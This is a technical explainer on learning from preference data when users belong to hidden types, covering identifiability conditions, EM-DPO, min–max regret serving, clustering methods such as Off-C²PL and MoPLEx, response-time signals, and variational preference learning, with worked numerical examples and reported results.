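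| Number of types | Yes-or-no labels per user | Choices among three per user | Rankings of three per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 15 | 8 | 3 |

Using fewer than three linked observations requires a stronger condition. *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020) lists one under which two are enough. With two user types and yes-or-no labels, this condition would require one type to always pick the short answer and the other to never pick it.

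### When each user answers only once

A dataset without user identifiers is no better for identifying user types than one with a single label per user. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024), which introduced EM-DPO, studies what such data can reveal. In its model, each user has a hidden vector β, and the reward is a sum of known features weighted by β. Its counterexample generalises the running example. Half of the users have the vector β and half have −β, so the pooled preference probability is 0.5 for every comparison, whatever β is.

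The difficulty extends beyond an even split. Two users with opposite vectors always average 0.5 on a comparison, so we can replace a pair with strong opposite tastes by a pair with weak opposite tastes, or by two indifferent users, without changing any pooled frequency. A bell-shaped population centred on indifference contains many such pairs, so we cannot determine how strong its tastes are from anonymous users' binary labels.

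Zhang and colleagues nevertheless prove that the same kind of data can be enough. When there are exactly two Bradley–Terry types, and users compare pairs drawn from a fixed list of at least five responses, the types and their weights are generically identifiable. Counting the unknowns makes the number five plausible. With n responses, each type has n − 1 free scores and the weight adds one more unknown, for a total of 2n − 1. The data supply one frequency for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four responses give seven unknowns and six frequencies, while five give nine unknowns and ten frequencies. Having enough frequencies doesn't prove identifiability, because nonlinear equations can have several solutions, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry and checked one concrete case by computer.

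The two results are compatible because a population of exact opposites is one of the exceptions that generic identifiability allows. If the two types are not exact opposites, there are no opposite pairs to replace. The positive result covers only two types and does not establish how much data is needed to identify them. In September 2026, Fang, Han and colleagues still described such mixtures as "notoriously difficult to analyze" in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*.

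The result is also hard to use for chatbots. A typical prompt in a preference dataset has two responses, not five. Even with five, a developer who solved each prompt separately would have to match the types on one prompt to those on the next. If the groups make up 70% and 30% of users, the developer can match them by size. If the groups are equal, matching them requires a reward model that shares features across prompts or some users who label more than one prompt.

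### Choosing among three responses

Chidambaram and colleagues propose solving this by showing each user three responses. Suppose we add a medium-length answer to the running example, with a reward halfway between the other two. Type 1 users then pick the short, medium and long answers with probabilities 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, and type 2 users with the reverse. Across the whole population, the shares are 0.36, 0.29 and 0.36, whereas each answer would get a third if everybody were indifferent. People with strong tastes in either direction seldom choose the middle option, so its share falls as tastes become stronger, even though the population still splits evenly on every two-way comparison.

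This inference depends on the form of the reward. If the reward allows medium answers to be unpopular in their own right, a single user type that slightly dislikes them would produce the same three shares. Users of that type would also prefer short to medium answers in 56% of two-way comparisons, so a few of those comparisons would distinguish the two explanations.

The general result is a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012 for models of consumer choice. One choice among at least three options from each of infinitely many users identifies the whole distribution of β, under three further conditions:

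- Extreme tastes are rare enough for the moments of the distribution to determine it. Normal and uniform distributions qualify.
- The features of each response vary freely over a region around zero.
- The responses that a user sees are independent of the user's β.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated personalities, the first two exact opposites, with each simulated user answering once. With two options, the best of the fitted models was 51.5% and 55.0% accurate on the opposite personalities and 65.1% accurate on the third. With three options, the figures were 58.4%, 58.4% and 63.4%. Models trained using the true types reached 76.0%, 77.3% and 71.0%. The third option improved accuracy on the opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, although some of the gain may come from the extra information in each choice. Accuracy remained well below that of the models trained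 using the true types, so identifiability does not guarantee a good fit from a finite dataset.

### Ranking a longer list

A user can also rank every response. The usual model is Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry. In this model, the user picks the top response with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, then picks the second from the rest in the same way, and so on.

Zhao and colleagues study the case in which each person ranks all m responses once. They prove that a mixture of M types is not strictly identifiable when m ≤ 2M − 1. In that range, some mixtures produce the same distribution of rankings as another mixture, but many may not. The limit is exact for two types, since three responses are too few and four are enough. Generic identifiability is much easier to achieve. It holds when m ≥ 6 and M ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, so six responses allow two types, eight allow six,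 and ten allow 24.

These limits matter when someone wants to interpret the types. Zhao and colleagues discuss an earlier analysis that fitted four types to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted the types as voting blocs. A model with these numbers is not strictly identifiable, and five candidates are too few for the generic identifiability result to apply, so a different set of blocs might explain the votes equally well.

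*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same limit to language-model feedback. In its example, half of the users rank four responses A, B, C, D, and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. If each user ranks only three of the four, the data look the same as if the two groups had ranked them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. The data show that people disagree about A and B and about C and D, but not whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, because no user ranks all four. In a synthetic test with three and four types, grouping users by pairwise comparisons was no more accurate than random guessing, while longer rankings recovered the groups.

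### Why the results agree

The negative result of Chidambaram and colleagues, that binary comparisons are insufficient, applies when each user gives only one comparison. It doesn't contradict the 2M − 1 rule, under which linked labels suffice, because that rule assumes several comparisons from the same user. Those comparisons can be binary. A ranking works for a similar reason. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a ranked list contains several pairwise preferences from one person. Even a single choice among three responses shows that the same person preferred one to the other two.

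Chidambaram and colleagues also consider many binary labels per user. They conclude that the number of labels per user must grow with the number of reward model parameters, because they want to recover each user's own vector from that user's labels alone. This takes at least as many different comparisons as there are parameters. They also assume that the probability of each choice is known exactly, which cannot be determined from a single label. Finding M types is easier, since users of the same type contribute to the same estimate.

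| Source | Feedback from each user | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chidambaram and colleagues | One binary label | Linear reward, any distribution of user vectors | Not identifiable |
| Zhang and colleagues (2022) | One binary label | Two types, the same five or more responses | Generically identifiable |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, after Fox and colleagues | One choice among three | Linear reward, varied features | Identifiable |
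| Zhao and colleagues (2016) | One ranking of m responses | M Plackett–Luce types | Not strictly identifiable if m ≤ 2M − 1 |
| Vandermeulen and Scott | 2M − 1 linked labels | Repeats of the same contrast, at most M types | Identifiable |

### What anonymous labels cannot estimate

A developer who wants one chatbot for everybody, and so estimates only the average reward, still cannot ignore user types in general. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that without information about the annotators, no method can learn the ranking of responses by average reward for every population, even with two responses and two types.

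The 30/70 population from the table shows why. Its average reward advantage for short answers is 0.3 · 3.13 − 0.7 · 0.83, or about 0.36. In its mirror image, 30% of users pick the short answer with probability 0.042 and 70% with probability 0.696, so the average advantage is −0.36. In both populations, the probability that a user picks the short answer is 0.5 for one label and 0.34 for both labels in a linked pair. Short answers are therefore the correct choice for the first population and long answers for the second, but neither single labels nor linked pairs can distinguish the two.

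Linked pairs do allow an approximate correction. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* adjusts a standard method by a term that depends on how much the reward difference varies between users. No estimator that works by minimising an average loss over anonymous labels can consistently estimate this variance. With two labels from the same person, the formula is

V ≈ (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / σ′(Δ)²

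Here J₁ is the probability that a person picks the short answer twice, J₂ is the probability that they pick the short answer and then the long one, Δ is the average reward difference and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. In the running example, J₁ = 0.34, J₂ = 0.16 and σ′(0) = 0.25, so V = 0.09/0.0625 = 1.44. The true variance is 1.39², or 1.92. The estimate is too low because the formula treats the logistic curve as a straight line, but it is still closer than the pooled model, which in effect sets the variance to zero.

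Suppose the data are much richer, with one user of each type labelling every pair, and the types are equally common. The odds that these users all choose the short answer, rather than all choosing the long one, are e raised to the sum of their reward advantages for the short answer. Dividing the logarithm of these odds by the number of types gives the average reward advantage exactly. But this calculation uses only the pairs on which all the users agree, and in the running example it would discard 68% of the pairs. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that with more than three Bradley–Terry types, any loss that trains a policy directly and converges to the right answer must discard every pair on which users disagree.

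In an experiment with three simulated user types, which preferred long, short and medium-length text, training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. For policies trained directly, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers sampled the simulated users repeatedly until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people. They suggest instead learning a reward for each type and averaging the rewards. This method uses all the labels but requires identifiable types, so even a developer who wants a single chatbot may need linked labels.

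### Response times as an extra signal

How long a person takes to choose is a second source of information, and it can be recorded without a user identifier. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites findings that response times often correlate with the reward differences that models learn from choices alone. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses response times to learn one reward shared by all users. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to anonymous users with different preferences.

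They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A person's evidence starts at zero and moves randomly, with an average speed v equal to the difference in reward between the two responses. The person picks the first response when the evidence reaches b, and the second when it reaches −b. If we ignore how long the choice takes, the probability of picking the first response is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry model. In the running example, users with either taste would take 13% less time on average than indifferent users with the same boundary b, a difference that can't be detected from choice frequencies.

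The method estimates v from each choice and its decision time t by coding the choice as z = 1 or −1 and multiplying it by a weight w(t). For a fixed v, the choice and the time are independent and z has mean tanh(bv), where b is the decision boundary, so w(t) must have mean v/tanh(bv). Echenique and colleagues derive the only smooth function that satisfies this for every v. The mean of z · w(t) over all users is then an unbiased estimate of the average reward difference, even if each user answers only once. The boundary b is unknown, but it can be inferred from the frequency of very fast decisions, which depends mainly on how far the evidence must move to reach the boundary. For responses with several features, a linear regression of these estimates on the feature differences gives the average preference vector.

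This avoids the impossibility result for average rewards by adding information, but it doesn't estimate user types. A developer learns what people want on average but can't tell which users want short answers.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The target was the average of preference vectors fitted to each person separately. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the method's estimate had a cosine similarity to the target of about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 using choices alone. The angular error fell from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6. The improvement is small, and the task had only two features.

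The method is harder to apply to chatbot responses. It assumes that everybody has the same boundary, but some annotators are more careful than others. The recorded time also includes reading, which may take far longer than deciding and depends on the length of the responses. An extended model allows for time not spent deciding, but standard preference datasets for language models do not yet record response times.

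### Planning the data collection

These results lead to several practical rules:

- Store a pseudonymous identifier with every label. It makes linked labels possible, and nobody can reconstruct the links afterwards.
- Decide on the largest number of types worth serving, M, and ask each user at least 2M − 1 comparable questions. One more makes it possible to test for additional types. For four types, that means eight binary comparisons. If this is too many, three rankings of three responses can identify up to eight types.
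- Repeat each contrast on new questions, and randomise which response comes first. If the type is meant to last for a user's whole history, spread the questions over several sessions, so that a passing mood doesn't look like a permanent taste.
- Vary the features of the responses separately. Zhao, Liu and Xia (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences*, give an example with two cars, one of which has both a higher price and better fuel economy. Two sets of parameters predict exactly the same choices, but one implies that richer buyers favour cheaper cars and the other implies the reverse. Likewise, if the longer response is always the more technical one, no number of users will separate the two tastes.
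- Assign at least some prompts and responses at random. If people who like short answers also ask simpler questions, a model may mistake a difference between questions for a difference in taste.
- Simulate the plan before paying for labels. Generate data from two populations that need different treatment, such as the 50/50 and 30/70 mixtures, at the planned size, and check that the fitted types differ.
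- After collecting the data, fit the model from several starting points. If equally good fits produce different types, the model may still predict choices well, but its types are not a reliable description of the users.
- Record response times, with reading time separate where possible. They can improve an estimate of the average user, but they don't replace linked labels.

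## Fitting a small number of user types

A developer who knew every user's type could fit each type's reward to the labels of its own users. A developer who knew the rewards could infer every user's type with Bayes' rule. Expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard algorithm for data from a mixture of sources, starts with neither and alternates between the two:

1. Guess the mixing weights and each type's reward.
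2. For each user i and type m, compute the belief b_i(m), the probability that user i belongs to type m given all of that user's labels.
3. Refit each type's reward to everybody's labels, counting user i's labels with weight b_i(m). Set each mixing weight to the average belief in that type.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

No round makes the recorded choices less probable, although the algorithm can settle on a poor solution.

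### One round by hand

Suppose four users each compare a short answer with a long one three times. The starting guess is that type 1 picks the short answer with probability 0.6 and type 2 with probability 0.4, and that the types are equally common.

| User | Short answers picked | Belief in type 1, first round | Belief in type 1, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 of 3 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Ben | 3 of 3 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
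| Cleo | 2 of 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Dan | 0 of 3 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Ana's first belief is 0.6³/(0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.77. The four beliefs add up to 2.37, so the new weight of type 1 is 2.37/4 = 0.59. Its new probability of picking the short answer is the weighted number of short picks divided by the weighted number of labels:

(0.77 · 3 + 0.77 · 3 + 0.60 · 2 + 0.23 · 0) / (3 · 2.37) = 0.82

The same calculation gives 0.44 for type 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the short answer's reward advantage is now 1.51 for type 1 and −0.22 for type 2. The second round uses these values and separates Dan from Ana and Ben much more sharply.

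After several more rounds, type 2 consists almost entirely of Dan, and its probability of picking the short answer approaches zero. No finite reward gap gives a probability of exactly zero, so the fitted gap grows without limit. A very large gap in a type with very few users suggests too little data, and a penalty on large rewards limits the gap.

### EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues combine EM with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model because it reverses the formula for the best policy in standard RLHF. Since that policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/τ), a policy π_m that is best for type m implies the reward

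r_m(x, y) = τ · log(π_m(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt and cancels in comparisons. The probability that a type m user picks response y from a displayed set Y is then

P_m(y | x, Y) = e^(r_m(x, y)) / Σ e^(r_m(x, y′)), summing over all y′ in Y

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Let P_m(i, j) be this probability for the j-th choice of user i. Each round of EM-DPO computes

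b_i(m) = w_m · Πⱼ P_m(i, j) / Σₖ wₖ · Πⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

w_m = the average of b_i(m) over all users

π_m = the policy that maximises Σᵢ b_i(m) · Σⱼ log P_m(i, j)

The last line is ordinary DPO with each user's labels weighted by the belief. The output is M language models, one per type, plus the mixing weights and the beliefs about each annotator's type. The published pseudocode leaves out τ, although the derivation includes it. Copying the pseudocode would make the beliefs far too confident, because the experiments use τ = 0.1.

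Chidambaram and colleagues call the type a latent factor. In latent-MDP terms, one annotator's labels form an episode, and the algorithm estimates the mixing weights and rewards of the M candidate types. The algorithm assumes that developers assign prompts without regard to type, so the probability of the prompt cancels when computing the belief over types. In chat logs, users write their own prompts, so the prompts may carry information about the user's type.

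For a test with linked labels, the researchers simulated respondents from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of national polling data. Of these, 15% were from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan. Each of the 1,500 training users answered 32 questions, choosing answers with probabilities that matched their country's poll results, and the simulation drew the rejected answer at random. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly.

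| Training method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per country, using the true labels | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 |
| EM-DPO | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| Clusters based on the text users preferred | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 76.5 |
| One pooled model | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |

EM-DPO averages 73.5% and the pooled model 73.0%. Using the true country labels raises the average only to 74.0%, so these data left little room for improvement. The evaluation also matched each country with the fitted model that suited it best, whereas a deployed system would have to choose a model without knowing the user's country.

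Chidambaram and colleagues emphasise the reward margin more, which is the average gap in implied reward between the chosen and rejected answers. EM-DPO's margins were about a third larger than the pooled model's, and also larger than those of the models trained with the true labels. The researchers suggest that the algorithm found structure within countries. But accuracy hardly changed, so the larger margins may only mean that the models were more confident.

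### Serving a user whose type is unknown

A new user arrives without a belief beyond the mixing weights, and the developer still has to choose a model. Chidambaram and colleagues propose a min–max regret rule. A type's regret is the reward that its users lose when they get some policy π instead of their own type's model:

R_m(π) = E[r_m under π_m] − E[r_m under π]

The rule picks the policy whose largest regret over the M types is smallest. We can illustrate this by weakening the preference of type 2 users in the running example, so that they pick long answers with probability 0.65 instead of 0.8. One model always gives short answers and the other always gives long ones. The reward is again 1 when the answer has the length the user would have picked.

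| Policy | Regret of type 1 | Regret of type 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Always long | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Short half of the time | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Short two thirds of the time | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The min–max rule gives short answers two thirds of the time, regardless of how common each type is. If 90% of users were type 2, always giving long answers would have an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.2 under the rule. The rule therefore limits regret for small groups, even when this raises the average regret across all users.

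An alternative, used by MaxMin-RLHF, is to maximise the lowest reward of any type. But comparisons determine each type's reward only up to an added constant, so rewards can't be compared directly across types. Minimising the largest regret avoids this problem, because regret is the difference between the best reward a type could get and the reward it does get, so the constant cancels. The scale of the rewards still matters. If a type's users choose carelessly, its fitted rewards and regrets are small, so it gets less protection.

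A developer can apply the rule by drawing one of the M models at random for each response, with probabilities calculated from a table like the one above. Chidambaram and colleagues also train a single new model. In each round, they weight each user's labels by the current weights of the types that the user probably belongs to, run DPO briefly, measure every type's regret, and increase the weights of the types with the most regret. After 20 rounds, the largest regret was 1.73 on the polling data, compared with 3.18 for the pooled model, and 3.44 on simulated personalities, compared with 4.14. These regrets are calculated from the rewards that EM-DPO fitted, so the method protects only groups that the algorithm has found.

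### How far apart the types must be

EM-DPO does not require a minimum difference between types, but telling similar types apart takes many labels per user. With 32 labels per user, a type that picks the short answer with probability 0.8 is easy to tell from one that picks it with probability 0.2. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the type that best fits a user's labels is the right one only about 70% of the time.

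Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, make the difference explicit. In their model, the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Users of the same type share a weight vector, and the vectors of different types are at least a distance γ apart. The developer doesn't know the number of types and sets a threshold γ̂ instead. The algorithm, Off-C²PL, estimates each user's vector separately and links two users only if

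distance between the estimates < γ̂ − α · (sum of the two error margins), where α ≥ 1

Suppose γ̂ = 0.5 and α = 1. Two users with error margins of 0.1 are linked if their estimates are less than 0.3 apart. If both margins are 0.3, the threshold is negative, so the users can't be linked. A user's error margin depends on the feature their choices reveal least about, so it would stay large even after a thousand comparisons between responses that differ only in length, because the user's taste in tone would still be uncertain. After linking users, the algorithm refits each user's vector to their own labels and those of everyone directly linked to them.

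With high probability, the reward lost by the resulting policy is at most, up to constants and logarithms,

√d · (1 + γ̂ · √N_W) / √λ

Here d is the number of features, N_W is the number of pooled labels from users with different tastes, and λ measures how much information the pooled data contain about the least-covered combination of features. Raising γ̂ links more users, which increases λ but may increase N_W. If γ̂ ≤ γ, no users of different types are linked and N_W is zero. The written summary of one experiment swaps the effects of a small and a large threshold, which contradicts both the linking rule and the theory.

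On 40 simulated users in eight clusters, Off-C²PL lost 95% less reward than a pooled fit but only 3% less than fitting every user separately. On summaries of Reddit posts labelled by real annotators, it lost 83% less than the pooled fit and 86% less than separate fits. For the Reddit test, the experimenters had to estimate the best possible policy from the full dataset, so the result measures how quickly the method approaches that estimate, not how well it predicts new choices.

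*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) studied new choices from the same source and found a much smaller benefit. The study divided 21 Reddit annotators into two groups and trained a reward model for each. These models correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of held-out choices, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model and 50% for guessing. All three models were so close to chance that the experiment provides little evidence about whether the annotators fall into groups.

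### Grouping rankings instead of users

MoPLEx, the method of Li and colleagues, also uses EM but computes a belief for each ranking rather than for each user. So two rankings by the same person can belong to different types. To make short rankings more informative, the method generates extra responses and places them below the ones people ranked. It then fits a mixture of M Plackett–Luce models. To save memory, it computes the scores of a few responses exactly and estimates the rest from gradients.

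MoPLEx assumes no minimum gap between types. Li and colleagues prove that the types are identifiable if there are at least M extra responses and their scores are distinct within every type. However, the proof also uses rankings in which an extra response comes first, and in the training data the extra responses always come last. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the extra responses help in practice.

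The extra responses in each ranking help. On UltraFeedback, a dataset that ranks four responses by helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, MoPLEx matched 70.9% of rankings to the right criterion. The best of three other mixture methods matched 27.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. On comparisons by 12 simulated demographic profiles, MoPLEx scored 57.1% and the best other method 19.6%. MoPLEx also correctly predicted the order of 75.0% of response pairs on UltraFeedback. This fell to 70.7% without the extra responses and to 65.5% with one type instead of four.

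EM-DPO was among the weaker methods, matching 26.9% and 18.3% of rankings correctly. But it relies on linked labels, which it doesn't have when assigning single rankings. MoPLEx is also limited for personalisation, because its belief about a ranking comes from the ranking itself, which doesn't exist yet when a user sends a new prompt. To choose a type then, a developer would have to combine beliefs from the user's earlier rankings.

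*Latent Preference Coding* (Gong, Guan and colleagues, 2025) uses discrete hidden codes that the system predicts from the prompt alone. These codes can capture that a maths question calls for correctness and a story for variety, but two users who send the same prompt get the same prediction.

| Method | What it groups | Assumed gap between types | Number of types |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO of Chidambaram and colleagues | Users, by probability | None | Set in advance |
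| Off-C²PL of Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues | Users, by links between pairs | At least γ | Unknown; the threshold γ̂ controls linking |
| MoPLEx of Li and colleagues | Single rankings, by probability | None, but extra responses need distinct scores | Set in advance |

### Choosing M

Adding a type never lowers the best achievable fit to the training data, so that fit can't determine the number of types, M. A better test uses people whose labels weren't used for fitting. The developer computes a belief about each person's type from some of their choices and uses it to predict the rest.

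In the running example, a pooled model predicts a new user's third choice correctly half the time. A two-type model given the user's first two choices is correct 68% of the time. The average log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the choice the user made, falls from 0.69 to 0.59. A third type would not improve the predictions further, so M should be 2.

Chidambaram and colleagues chose the number of types, M, using a validation set of many labels from a small, diverse group of users. Accuracy showed no trend as M increased. The reward margin levelled off at about four types, so they used M = 4 for both datasets, even though one of them contained only three simulated personalities. Li and colleagues obtained a clearer result with their 12 profiles. MoPLEx's ranking accuracy rose from 65.2% with four types to 69.6% with eight and 76.4% with 12, then barely changed with 16 (76.7%).

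The number of labels per user also limits M, because identifying the types from yes-or-no comparisons may take 2M − 1 repeats of the same contrast. Memory is another limit, because EM-DPO's memory use grows in proportion to M.

### Recognising a bad fit

**Poor starting values.** If both types in the hand-worked example start at 0.6, every belief is 0.5. Both types then refit to the overall frequency of 8/12, and no later round separates them. Nearly identical fitted models, with every user's belief equal to the mixing weights, indicate this problem. EM-DPO would have the same problem if it started from identical copies of one language model with equal beliefs, so Chidambaram and colleagues use K-means clustering for the first assignment.

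EM can also find different types from different starts, and an average score may hide this. When Li and colleagues ran EM-DPO on UltraFeedback with three random seeds, the standard deviation was only 0.9 points for average ranking accuracy, but 8.3 points for helpfulness and 7.4 for honesty. Developers should therefore run EM from several starts, match up the types, and check whether the same users end up together. Shashidhar and colleagues report an example of the kind of change to look for. When they used eight numbers to represent each of 21 annotators, they listed annotators 8 and 9 as highly similar, at 0.80. With 16 numbers per annotator, the highest similarity they listed was 0.45, between annotators 3 and 5.

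**Large groups can absorb small ones.** EM maximises the total fit, so when M is too small, splitting a large group may improve the fit more than giving a small group its own type. In Li and colleagues' test with 12 profiles, EM-DPO assigned 58.8% of one profile's rankings correctly but only 2.4% of another's. Opposite preferences can also cancel out in a pooled model, so that a third group determines what it learns. On Chidambaram and colleagues' three simulated personalities, the pooled model was 53.2% and 51.2% accurate on the two with opposite preferences and 66.6% accurate on the third, where it beat EM-DPO.

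When a fitted type absorbs a smaller group, users within that type differ more than the model predicts. Suppose 80% of a type's users pick the short answer with probability 0.8, and the other 20%, the absorbed group, pick it with probability 0.2. The fitted probability is 0.68. If every user had this probability, the number of short answers picked in ten labels would have a variance of 2.2 across users, but the actual variance is 7.4.

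**Careless annotators fitted as a type.** Liu and colleagues note in their survey for statisticians that annotators differ in expertise, attention and consistency as well as in values. A mixture model can fit the inconsistent annotators as one of its types. That type's choice probabilities are all close to 0.5, or its rewards are a scaled-down copy of another type's. A separate chatbot for this type would not serve a distinct set of preferences.

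**Users who fit no type.** The beliefs about a user's type always sum to one, so a high belief only means that the other types fit worse. Suppose two types pick the short answer with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a user picks it 60 times out of 100. The belief in type 1 is then practically 1, even though the expected count for that type is 80 with a standard deviation of 4, which puts the user five standard deviations away. Developers can detect such users by comparing their choices with those expected from their most likely type. Off-C²PL leaves users unlinked both when they are unlike everyone else and when they have too few labels. When data is scarce, Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues select further comparisons on the features they know least about. On the Reddit data, 500 such comparisons left a loss 57.5% smaller than random ones did.

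More types may not help users who have plenty of labels and unusual tastes. *PEBS* (2026), which deals with annotators who use a rating scale differently, applies partial pooling. This method combines each person's own data with the population average to estimate their value. If the population average counts as much as 20 labels split evenly, the estimate for the user with 60 short picks out of 100 is (60 + 10)/(100 + 20) = 0.58, which is much closer to the user's observed 0.6 than type 1's 0.8 is.

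## Learning to turn a user's past choices into a hidden vector

A type label is too coarse for a user whose tastes fall between the fitted types. Variational preference learning (VPL) instead describes each user with a hidden vector z. A neural network called the encoder infers z from the user's past comparisons. It learns from many users at once, so a new user doesn't need a separate training run. Poddar and colleagues call this approach a latent variable model. In latent-MDP terms, z replaces the user type, and the encoder outputs an approximate belief about z.

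### From comparisons to a personal reward

For language models, VPL works as follows:

1. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. For each of the user's comparisons, a small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses.
3. An attention layer, which weighs the comparisons against one another, merges the results into a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each coordinate of z.
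4. The system draws z from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.
5. A second network, the reward model, takes z and the embedding of a new response and outputs a reward r(x, y, z).

The Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability that the user chooses y₁ over y₂ as σ(r(x, y₁, z) − r(x, y₂, z)). The draw in step 4 has the form z = μ + s · ε, where ε is standard normal noise. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), in restating the method, calls this form the reparameterisation trick. The trick confines the randomness to ε, so training can adjust μ and s by ordinary gradient descent.

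In the running example, z needs only one coordinate, the reward advantage of the short answer. Suppose z follows a standard normal distribution before we see any choices. If a user then picks the short answer three times out of three, Bayes' rule gives a mean of about 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.8, and a good encoder would output roughly these numbers. In practice, the vectors are much longer. Poddar and colleagues used 512 coordinates with GPT-2 and 1,024 with Llama 2.

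### The training objective

Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the recorded choices averaged over every possible z. This average is an integral over hundreds of dimensions, which is too expensive to compute. VPL instead maximises a quantity that can't exceed the logarithm of that probability, known as the evidence lower bound:

E_h [ E_{z ~ q(z | D_h)} [ log σ(r(x, y_w, z) − r(x, y_l, z)) ] − β · KL(q(z | D_h) ‖ p(z)) ]

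Here h is a user, D_h is the set of that user's comparisons, and y_w and y_l are the chosen and rejected responses. The encoder's distribution over z is q, and p is the prior, usually a standard normal.

The first term is high when the user's actual choices are probable given the vector z. It trains the encoder and the reward model together, because predictions can improve either when z is more informative or when the reward model uses it better. The second term penalises the encoder when its distribution differs from the prior, which limits how much information z can contain about one person's comparisons. The derivation gives β = 1, and a smaller β weakens the penalty.

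Poddar and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for the simpler of their two language datasets and to 0 for the other, so their main language results don't use the second term. If the encoder doesn't receive the comparison being predicted, the first term alone is still a lower bound on the log probability that the model gives to that comparison. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), which combines this kind of encoder with reward components shared across users, explicitly splits each person's data this way, into one set for inference and another for prediction.

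The penalty can still matter. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar encoder but trains it on the responses users wanted, and uses z to rescale a small update to the language model's weights. With one example per user, removing the penalty reduced the word overlap between the model's responses and the wanted ones from 0.42 to 0.27.

The individual coordinates of z have no fixed meaning, because rotating every user's vector and adjusting the encoder and reward model to match leaves all predictions unchanged. This is the continuous version of label switching. Coordinate 7, for example, may represent brevity in one training run and something else in the next.

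### Training a policy on the learned rewards

To train the policy π(a | s, z), VPL draws many vectors from the prior, computes rewards for each, and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The penalty therefore also serves to keep real users' vectors close to those the policy was trained on, which nothing ensures when β = 0.

Another difficulty, which Poddar and colleagues found, is that the scale of the rewards can vary widely from one value of z to another. If a simulated user always picks the same answer, a reward gap of 10 between the two answers predicts the choice almost perfectly, and so does a gap of 100, so the fitted gap depends on arbitrary details of training. A policy trained for all users together then learns mostly from the users whose rewards happen to be large.

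VPL's remedy is to replace the reward with the average probability of winning a comparison:

r̃(s, z) = the average over other states s′ of σ(r(s, z) − r(s′, z))

Suppose the fitted rewards for three answers are 0, 5 and 10 for one user and 0, 50 and 100 for another. The new rewards are 0.003, 0.5 and 0.997 for the first user and 0, 0.5 and 1 for the second, so the two users count about equally. The new reward is in effect a Borda count for a single user, and it loses much of the information about how strong the user's preferences are. In a simulated maze, the new reward led to a higher success rate than unscaled rewards or two simpler ways of rescaling them.

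When a new user arrives, the system collects a few comparisons from them, runs the encoder on these and passes the resulting z to the policy. In the maze, the policy performed as well with half as many answers when Poddar and colleagues picked the most informative questions instead of random ones.

### The 2024 results

Poddar and colleagues tested the full method, including the policy, on simulated robots. In one task, where a robot had to put a bowl where its owner wanted it, VPL outperformed the pooled model even with 100 simulated users who ranked five places differently. The language experiments tested only the reward model. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly. The middle column shows results for Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, which estimates a distribution of scores but doesn't infer who is choosing.

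| Test | Pooled model | Distribution of scores | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs (GPT-2) | 94.9 | 95.0 | 100 |
| Pets, disputed pairs (GPT-2) | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two types (GPT-2) | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| UltraFeedback, two types (Llama 2) | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 |
| UltraFeedback, four types (GPT-2) | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

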